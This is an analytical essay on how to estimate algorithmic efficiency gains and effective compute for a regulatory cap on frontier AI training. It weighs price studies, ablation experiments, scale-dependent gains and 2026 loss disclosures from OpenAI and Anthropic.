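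A cap on the most advanced models concerns frontier progress. The old methods may never have reached the new level, as in the study of image recognition, so a regulator has to extend the old methods' curve beyond the data. Catch-up studies don't need to extrapolate because they look only at levels that several models have reached.

Catch-up rates would matter again if the cap applied to every company. A company well behind the leaders could distil from their models, improve on its own previous model by far more than fourfold, and still be behind. Under a rule that compared each company only with its own past, this would be a larger breach than a smaller improvement by the leader.

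### What falling prices measure

Prices give another view of efficiency. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest prices per token that providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which gave the cost of running the whole test. A model with low prices but very long answers therefore doesn't look cheaper than it is. They then fitted this formula:

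ln(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The researchers focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. Among these, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

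Some of the fall came from competition between companies and some from cheaper chips. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, so providers cannot charge much above cost. To remove the effect of cheaper chips, they divided by the yearly fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year. The estimates were 3.2 for the science questions (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3 for mathematics (1.4 to 7.9).

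The threefold figure depends on the choice of models. With all open models included, the result for the science questions drops to 0.85, with an interval of 0.43 to 1.7. A value below 1 means the cost of a given score rose. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the makers of the added models were pursuing different goals, such as speed. The rate also varies with the score level. Before the adjustments for competition and hardware, costs on the science questions fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

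The larger difficulty for a cap is that these figures measure the cost of inference, or running a finished model, while effective compute concerns training. A laboratory can make a model cheaper to run by distilling it into a smaller one, without learning to train better models for less money. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the best models became larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning.

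### Three estimates near three

Three estimates of algorithmic progress are similar. The eight-month regression estimate is equivalent to a gain of 2.8 times a year, Gundlach and colleagues found about 3 from price data, and Amodei, a well-placed insider, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that there are "three totally different stories" behind these figures. In Byrnes's view, the regression mostly reflects a few old innovations that became more valuable as training runs grew, and the price trend mostly reflects distillation.

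Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. The company buys more chips, the larger system is harder to coordinate, and the share falls to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. They have made the system 1.5 times more productive, but multiplying that gain by the growth in the company's compute would count the same operations twice. Amodei's wording supports this suspicion, because he gave his higher figure after noting that an earlier estimate of 1.68 times a year had left out efficiency and hardware. A count of the operations performed in training already includes gains from better use of chips, so a regulator who uses that count should leave those gains out of the efficiency multiplier.

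Byrnes checks the argument against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to tuning for the hardware and 8 to better data. Only the algorithms and data would clearly count towards effective compute, and together they account for a 40-fold gain, or about 1.7 times a year. The breakdown is guesswork, and Byrnes has no experience of training language models, but it shows how training costs can halve every nine months while algorithms and data improve much more slowly.

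The agreement is weak evidence for other reasons. The regression and the price study share an author, Neil Thompson, and the regression's revised interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year is wide enough to fit most plausible price results. Training and inference also should not improve at the same rate, so matching figures for the two may be a sign that the estimates disagree. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the cost of running a model grows with the square root of its training compute. If better algorithms cut the training compute for a given capability threefold, the model would be only about 1.7 times cheaper to run. A threefold fall in running costs would imply a ninefold gain in training, or a separate source of savings such as distillation.

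In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, pools the price study's figure for science questions with three estimates from training and gets an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli wants to work out how much AI research a fixed stock of chips could do, so inference efficiency is the right quantity and the training estimates are used only as a cross-check. A regulator enforcing a cap on training needs an estimate of training efficiency instead, and should not use the price figure to narrow the range.

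Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives more weight to the overlap because he doubts that different approaches would all point to gains of several times a year by coincidence. That is a fair argument that gains are several times a year, but not that they are three times rather than ten. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

### Faster growth since 2024

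An average over many years is a poor guide if the pace has changed. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the slope went from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. Because the index follows the logarithm of compute, doubling its slope squares the factor by which effective compute grows each year. At the average k, that factor would have risen from about 8 to about 60.

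One such break is weak evidence, because Ho and colleagues' detection method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when they ran it on artificial data with no acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, which were the ECI, a separate index of mathematics benchmarks, and the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

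The fourth measure, built from a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. Several curves also fitted nearly as well as the best one, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The calculation of 60 times a year also takes its k from models that do not reason at length, which weakens it.

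Scores for single models are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, 154.0 points, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, or 0.84 in the older units. At the average k, one doubling of effective compute therefore adds about 2.8 points, and a fourfold step adds about 5.5. Gemini 3 Pro's range is 6.8 points wide, or a factor of 5.5 in effective compute. With either extreme of k from the three Meta families, the factor would be about 4 or 11. The conversion is rough because Epoch AI has since added data and refitted the index.

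The previous model in the series, Gemini 2.5 Pro from June 2025, has 146.2 points, with a range of 143.7 to 149.4. The ranges don't overlap, so the newer model is clearly better. The gap of 7.8 points corresponds to a sevenfold step. If the two errors were independent, the step could be from about 2.6 to 25 times, and a regulator could not tell whether Google had stayed within a cap of 4, 6 or 10 times. Errors common to both scores would narrow this range, and uncertainty about k would widen it.

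The clearest case of a sudden jump comes from Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scores about 153 points, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months later, scores about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining 15 to 16 points a year, so a jump of about 8 points equals roughly six months of progress at the earlier rate.

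The estimated acceleration depends on where the new trend begins. Anthropic calculated that growth had become 1.9 times faster if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times faster if it came at Opus 4.6. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research but published no details, and said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend.

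If Anthropic's points are the same size as the public ones, eight points equal an increase of about 7.4 times in effective compute, from algorithms and any extra training compute together. That would exceed a cap of 2, 4 or 6 times but comply with a cap of 10. The size of the step also depends heavily on which model is treated as the predecessor, since Opus 4.7 was an ordinary step forward from Opus 4.6 but a step back from Mythos Preview.

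### Whether index points are equal steps

These conversions assume that a point represents the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI describes the index as linear and says that, in theory, a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" at any level. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has this property. Degrees Celsius are equal steps of temperature because physics defines temperature independently of any thermometer, but no comparable theory exists for AI capability.

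The logistic curve determines how many units on the index a gain in benchmark score represents. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis points out that other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well but would space the models differently. The formula also requires the curve to have the same basic shape for every benchmark, which is only approximately true of real benchmarks.

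Benchmarks also change as models do. Designers choose questions that separate the best current systems, and many benchmarks since 2024 have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. That could produce a bend in the index even if underlying progress had been steady. METR's time horizon might have the same problem, because it combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and its bend comes near the point where the two sets meet. The two measures would then not be independent evidence of an acceleration. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive.

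Defenders of the index have some good answers. Lewis accepts that the order of the models holds, and that a different curve would change the gaps between neighbouring models more than the overall picture. Each index value also has a concrete meaning, because Epoch AI converts it back into an expected score on each benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the index also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of a separate measure, METR's time horizons, though this is weaker support if Lewis is right that the two measures share a distortion.

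The objection matters less for Scher's method, which compares the compute used by models with about the same score. This requires only the order of the models, so unequal steps have little effect. The objection matters more for frontier estimates, because Ho and colleagues measured k on Meta's models, which Epoch AI now places between about 91 and 128 points, and applied it to models as high as 150. If a point near the top represents a different amount of progress, k is different there too, and so is the multiplier. Their results hint at this: the most capable of the three families gave a much lower k than the other two, and they could not explain why.

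## Controlled training experiments and the effect of scale

Regressions and benchmark studies use existing models, whose developers usually changed algorithms, data and compute together. An experiment can separate the three. Researchers train one model with the old recipe and one with the new, test both on the same text, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. To find out which part of a recipe matters, they put back one old component at a time, a procedure called ablation. The experimenter sets the data and compute for each run, so the selection bias that Whitfill described cannot arise.

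An early example is *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), the OpenAI study of image recognition that gave a 16-month halving time. It found that the best design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. The newer design needed fewer passes through the training images and fewer operations per pass. The figure of 44 also depends on how efficiently AlexNet's developers trained it. If they had stopped after 62 passes, the gain would have been 30 times. Comparisons of language models have the same problem when the older training recipe is wasteful or badly tuned.

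### How little the small experiments recovered

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. They started from a modern transformer and tested five kinds of component:

- the activation function, a simple formula that the network applies to its internal numbers
- the positional encoding, which represents the order of the tokens
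- normalization, which keeps the internal numbers in a stable range
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training
- the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the parameters

Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Changes to normalization and the optimizer helped most. The common learning-rate schedules performed about equally well.

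Gundlach and colleagues found that the separate compute savings did not multiply when combined. Their baseline was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the recurrent design that led the field before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

A later experiment on data and model design shows a similar shortfall. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel and Han took one open model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations. They compared models by their combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is a poor measure when the training text changes. At the largest budget, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor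 of 12.0 and the newest model recipe by a factor of 3.7, which would make a factor of 44 if the two gains multiplied. But comparing the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair gave a gain of only about 15 times over six years, or 1.57 times a year.

Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because a simple sum of the two effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add up in scores need not multiply in compute. In both experiments, the combined gain was about a third of the product of the separate gains. A regulator who multiplied the gains from each improvement on a laboratory's list would have overstated the efficiency multiplier about threefold, an error nearly as large as a fourfold cap.

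The yearly rate of 1.57 is also well below the 2.8 implied by an eight-month halving time. Patel and Han give several reasons for the gap, including the small scale of their runs, their models' shared tokenizer, and their choice of recipes and benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a collection of text, scored much worse than those trained on the older collection it replaced. The Pile contains patents, legal opinions and computer code, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The 2022 model recipe, GPT-NeoX, did worse than GPT-2 on the benchmarks at the largest budget but was better at predicting held-out text.

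*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similarly modest saving, a factor of about 3.5, from three widely used improvements combined in a model with 165 million parameters. One of them, FlashAttention, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, as Gundlach and colleagues note, so part of the 3.5 may not count towards effective compute.

Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies for some innovations they did not test themselves, namely better data (3 times), tokenizers (1.6 times) and mixture of experts (2 times), a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Multiplying these by the factor of 7.9 from their own experiments gives about 76. The 22,000-fold extrapolation is 290 times what small experiments can explain.

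### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by training each design at a range of sizes. Their transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted a scaling law, with the floor L₀ set at 1.9:

| Design | Scaling exponent α |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

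The modern transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage over the LSTM widens. Setting the two fitted losses equal gives the efficiency multiplier at any training compute C:

multiplier = constant × C^(α_new / α_old − 1)

With exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, the power is about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the multiplier was 7.9 at a loss 3.4 above the floor and 29 at a loss 2.5 above it. The multiplier was about 77 when extrapolated to the training runs of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. The two transformers have nearly equal exponents, so the smaller improvements since 2017 save about the same share of compute at every size.

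The other scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan had recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. With ten times more compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 5.4 times larger and uses 1.9 times more text. The better rule, known as Chinchilla, increases both by about the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference from published formulas, without training new models. The two rules perform almost equally well at 10^20 operations. At 1.3 × 10^22, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. By the same formula, the reduction would be a factor of about 18 at 10^24.

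At the 2023 level, the multipliers are 352 for the move from LSTMs to transformers under the Kaplan rule, 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for everything else, including mixture of experts. Together they give 3,360, or nearly twelve doublings, and the first two multipliers account for 88% of those doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the gap.

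Anson Ho objected in Epoch AI's newsletter that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and that an earlier version of the study extrapolated the results to 10^23. Whether gains depend on scale might differ at larger scales. The current version extrapolates less far but is still very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations, the total efficiency gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, far smaller than those changes, but it does not account for poor tuning. Few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap.

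The finding that efficiency gains depend on scale is more secure than the estimate of the total gain. In these experiments, the transformer's advantage clearly grew with compute. A regression that attributes falling compute requirements to the passage of time would therefore credit time with some of the gains from larger training runs. Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) estimates the size of this effect using figures from the earlier version of the study. By its estimate, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 operations. The doubling time for efficiency is about 7 months in the first case and about 13 in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer alone.

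On this view a limit on physical compute would also hold back algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the idea in one formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the available algorithms, T is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. Better algorithms help only if the laboratory has enough compute to use them. While A is larger than T, capability grows with the square of training compute, so doubling the compute would reach a fourfold cap without any new discovery.

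The same work offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that work well in large training runs because they expected the runs to grow. If compute had been limited, they might have looked for methods that work better at a constant size. Experiments on past innovations cannot show how successful that search would have been.

### Speed-ups that shrink

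Some innovations lose value as models grow, and the clearest evidence concerns optimizers. Developers of large models have long used the optimizer AdamW, and the inventors of its rivals often claim that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times faster. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the amount of text that the Chinchilla law recommends.

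Wen and colleagues found that many claims of optimizers faster than AdamW rested on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which is as large as the speedup claimed for many of its rivals. When they tuned every optimizer with similar care, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage of the best alternatives fell from a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 in the smallest models to about 1.1 in the largest.

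Even the 1.1-fold figure may overstate the saving, because Wen and colleagues counted the tokens each optimizer needed, not the operations, and the fastest optimizers do extra work at every step. A good implementation can keep that overhead below 10%, but this could still cancel most of the saving. However, imperfect tuning might explain part of the decline, because they extrapolated the settings for the largest models from smaller ones instead of repeating the full search.

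Comparing two optimizers halfway through training may also pick the wrong winner, because their loss curves can cross several times near the end, as the learning rate falls. An independent study of the same question ranked some optimizers differently. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how much text each team's models processed between weight updates.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Entrants publish their code, so anyone can check that their changes work together, which separate ablations cannot guarantee. Muon, one of the best optimizers in Wen and colleagues' comparison, first became known there. But entrants are ranked by time, which they can reduce with faster code that saves no operations. Because the target is fixed and the models are small, a record also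 doesn't show whether the gain would grow or shrink in a frontier training run. Entrants also tune their methods to that one target.

Better data might lose value with scale too. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Tillman cites a study which found that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. If this is right, the 12-fold gain from data at 10^19 operations would overstate the gain at the frontier. An inspector who tested a laboratory's new recipe only on small models could therefore overestimate or underestimate its benefit at larger scales, depending on which innovations it contained.

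### The predecessor or a fixed reference

When gains depend on scale, the efficiency multiplier also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute grows at the historical rate. Compared with an LSTM, the models' efficiency multiplier grows by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs get larger. Compared with a dense transformer, in which every token uses the whole network, the same models have a constant multiplier of 2.

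The second growth rate of zero depends on the assumption that mixture of experts saves a constant factor of 2. Tillman cites two studies that contradict this. One found a gain of about 7 times at 10^22 operations and the other found 20 times at 10^20, and in both the gain grows with compute. Other tests may find smaller gains because, according to a comment under *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, mixture-of-experts and dense models need very different amounts of text per active parameter at equal compute, and a test that ignores this will understate the gain. A larger gain that grows with compute would make the second growth rate positive, but it would still differ from the first.

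The choice of reference can decide whether a laboratory complies with a cap, even if it makes no algorithmic improvements. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, effective compute relative to an LSTM grows as training compute to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. If a laboratory trains its next transformer with the same recipe and four times the compute, the generation step is 4 times relative to the predecessor's recipe but about 6.9 times relative to the LSTM, which would exceed a cap of 4 or 6 times.

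*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented figures that are closer to current practice. In it, a mixture-of-experts model needs 1.1 times less compute than a dense model at 10^20 operations and 4 times less at 10^25. A laboratory that tested the method only at the smaller size would think it could raise its training compute 3.6-fold and stay under a fourfold cap. If it then trained at 10^25 operations, the method alone would use up the whole cap.

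Suppose the saving rises steadily between Davidson's two points, as a straight line on logarithmic axes. It would be about 1.8 at 10^22 operations and 3.1 at 10^24. Three successive models could then look like this:

| Model | Method | Training compute | Saving over a dense model | Step, dense reference | Step, predecessor's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | dense | 10^24 | 1 | – | – |
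| Second | mixture of experts | 10^24 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Third | mixture of experts | 4 × 10^24 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The second model gets the same result under both rules because its predecessor was dense. The third adds only compute, and it complies with a fourfold cap only if the regulator compares it with the second model's method. The total increase from the first model to the third is 14.4-fold with the fixed reference and 12.4-fold if the regulator multiplies the increases between consecutive models.

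Davidson writes about a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI algorithms very quickly while the supply of chips barely grows. Past gains could be a poor guide to such a period because laboratories achieved some of them only by increasing training compute after discovering a method. Davidson argues that the size of this distortion depends on how often a company measures its progress. If a company discovered mixture of experts at 10^22 operations and next measured it at 10^25, it would record a fourfold saving instead of a saving of about 1.8 times. If its training runs had grown only threefold in the meantime, the overstatement would be about 13%. Davidson concludes that the distortion is small, based on a guess that companies measure every few months. The guess is plausible for companies that constantly test new recipes, but their measurement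 practices are private.

He describes two ways to do the calculation, again with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the efficiency multiplier is about 3.3. The company could instead use its 2026 methods to train a model with 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the multiplier is 2.5. The second figure better shows what research achieved without more compute.

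For a cap, the first calculation fits the definition of effective compute because it uses the model that the company actually trained. It gives a generation step of 10^26 / 10^25, or 10. Multiplying the growth in compute by the scaled-down figure would give only 7.5. A rule with a limit between 7.5 and 10 would have to state which calculation it requires, since Davidson's imaginary company would exceed the limit only under the first.

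A fixed reference puts all models on a single scale, but nobody is likely to train an LSTM with 10^25 operations, so its loss at that size will remain an extrapolation. If the reference is the previous generation's method, a laboratory can rerun it much closer to the amount of compute that matters. But the unit then changes with every generation, and two laboratories with different histories would measure their improvements against different curves.

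### Post-training gains expressed as compute

All of these experiments concern pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Davidson and three colleagues, applies the same idea to improvements made after pretraining. For each technique, it estimates how much extra training compute would have raised a benchmark score by the same amount. Anson Ho, summarizing the paper for Epoch AI, puts the usual gain from a single innovation at 5 to 30 times and calls the method a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Even a gain of 5 times would exceed a cap of 2 or 4 times.

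The survey came before reasoning models. In 2025 Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the first reasoning models' gains on science and competition mathematics benchmarks were equivalent to using roughly 10 times more compute. Epoch AI also lists an informal figure of 3 times a year for all post-training from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic gave no reasoning for it. None of these numbers comes from an experiment like that of Gundlach and colleagues, who trained models of several sizes with both old and new methods to compare them.

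Gains from reasoning are hard to express as a multiplier on training compute. The multiplier depends on how many of the benchmarks favour reasoning, and part of the gain comes from extra compute each time someone uses the model, which a count of training operations leaves out.

It is also unclear how post-training gains depend on scale. Tillman thinks reinforcement learning probably works better in larger models, because a model must solve some problems by chance before a reward can reinforce the right behaviour. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the saving from the transformer varies with training compute, but no study has yet done the same for post-training. Such an experiment would be difficult to design because reinforcement learning comes after many choices about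 data and earlier training that also affect the result.

Outside researchers can test only the methods that developers publish. Gundlach and colleagues tested no innovations from after 2023, and the newest recipe Patel and Han tested was for OLMo-2, an open model from the non-profit institute Ai2. A frontier laboratory can compare its own recipes from last year and this year, using far more compute than outside researchers have. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data from such comparisons.

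## What laboratories' own records show

AI companies rarely publish measurements of their own progress, but three disclosures in late 2026 gave outsiders their best view so far. The evaluation organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after its staff had worked inside the company. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on 22 November, and Anthropic published a loss curve on 4 December. These data come from frontier training runs and extend into 2026, whereas the regressions used mostly small models and their data ended in 2023.

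### OpenAI's loss figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress. In his view, intelligence comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data, and the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness it. He published OpenAI's scores as a first step, although competitors can now see more clearly where the company stands.

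The scores are log-perplexities, another name for pretraining loss. They cover the base versions of 13 models, according to METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). OpenAI tested all the models on the same set of code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of the training data. overfeed.news lists the main figures in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last row of the table gives the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities.

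| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Pachocki's next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Testing every model on the same text avoids much of the noise in the published record, where one change of tokenizer could look like more than three years of progress. But the figures apply only to this set of code. Code is more repetitive than prose, so these losses cannot be compared with losses on Wikipedia text.

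Progress was very uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2, and an internal model at the end of OpenAI's chart is even further ahead.

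A regulator who measured generation steps by loss alone would have recorded almost no growth in effective compute at OpenAI for most of three years, then several large steps within one year.

### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the internal model. The bend came in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before it and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

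The sevenfold speed-up is partly due to a slow baseline. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than it would fall in three years at 0.022 a year, so the first part of the line averages an early drop and a long stall. If a full year separated those two models, loss was falling by 0.08 a year before the stall, and the 2026 rate is only about twice that.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that ordinary research could have produced the bend. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, long enough for another very large training run, which outsiders think takes three to four months. gw doesn't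 claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the explanation that others must beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

On gw's account, the steep fall should not last, because a backlog of improvements would run out. But Pachocki thinks a similar surge of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that he expects AI itself to contribute to them. A few more models should show which account is closer. At 0.156 a year, a laboratory with a loss of 0.76 would enter Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

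A laboratory with a backlog of unused improvements could also exceed a per-generation cap with no extra training compute. At an eight-month halving time, applying two years of improvements at once would produce an eightfold gain, which is above a fourfold cap.

The test may also have affected the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. He doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, discusses Ord's critique that OpenAI measures loss on code, while developers have trained recent models with more emphasis on code. Loss on code could then fall faster than loss on other text.

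Ivanov measured open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, and found that the three sets of scores correlated strongly. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI's models have different training data, and a few models could still be unusually good at code even if the scores correlate strongly across many models.

The long stall may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict and the loss per token rises. Some real progress after GPT-4 would then be missing from the chart, making the trend before 2026 look flatter than it was.

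Capability indices do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR published a possible explanation on 5 December, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR researchers including Megan Kinniment and Manish Shetty suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The explanation is a hypothesis, and METR describes the note containing it as less reviewed than its usual research reports.

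The hypothesis fits how the two measures work. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps, does not lower a base model's loss, but it can raise benchmark scores considerably. Better use of long answers could have kept the indices rising in 2024 and 2025 while loss stayed flat. If those gains slowed in 2026 as loss began to fall, the indices could have stayed on their old trend. A regulator using loss would then see progress at OpenAI suddenly accelerate, while one using an index would see it continue steadily.

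### From loss to an efficiency multiplier

OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date of each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, praised it as rare transparency from a closed laboratory, but would like to see loss plotted against training compute. Without the compute figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall in loss came from better algorithms rather than larger training runs.

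The loss figures don't even give the total increase in effective compute. Under the simple scaling law, with its floor L₀ and exponent α, that increase would be:

increase in effective compute = ((older loss − L₀) / (newer loss − L₀))^(1/α)

For losses of 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model, the increase is about 6 times with a floor of 0 and an exponent of 0.1. It is 37 times if the exponent is 0.05, and more than 1,000 times if the floor is also 0.4. These floors and exponents are invented, but they show that the increase can't be estimated well from two losses without the curve that connects them. A laboratory that has trained models of many sizes with the same recipe can fit that curve itself.

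Anthropic has disclosed a little about its compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows the company's loss curve beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the OpenAI team behind the 2020 scaling rule. He wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, though outsiders had usually assumed more.

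That upper limit supports Kaplan's claim about algorithms. If Anthropic started near 10^25 operations, Ho and colleagues' figure for a frontier training run in 2024, its training compute grew less than tenfold in two years. At the historical pace it would have grown sixteenfold. But the actual compute could be well below the limit, and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations has a very different efficiency multiplier from an equally good one trained with 9 × 10^25.

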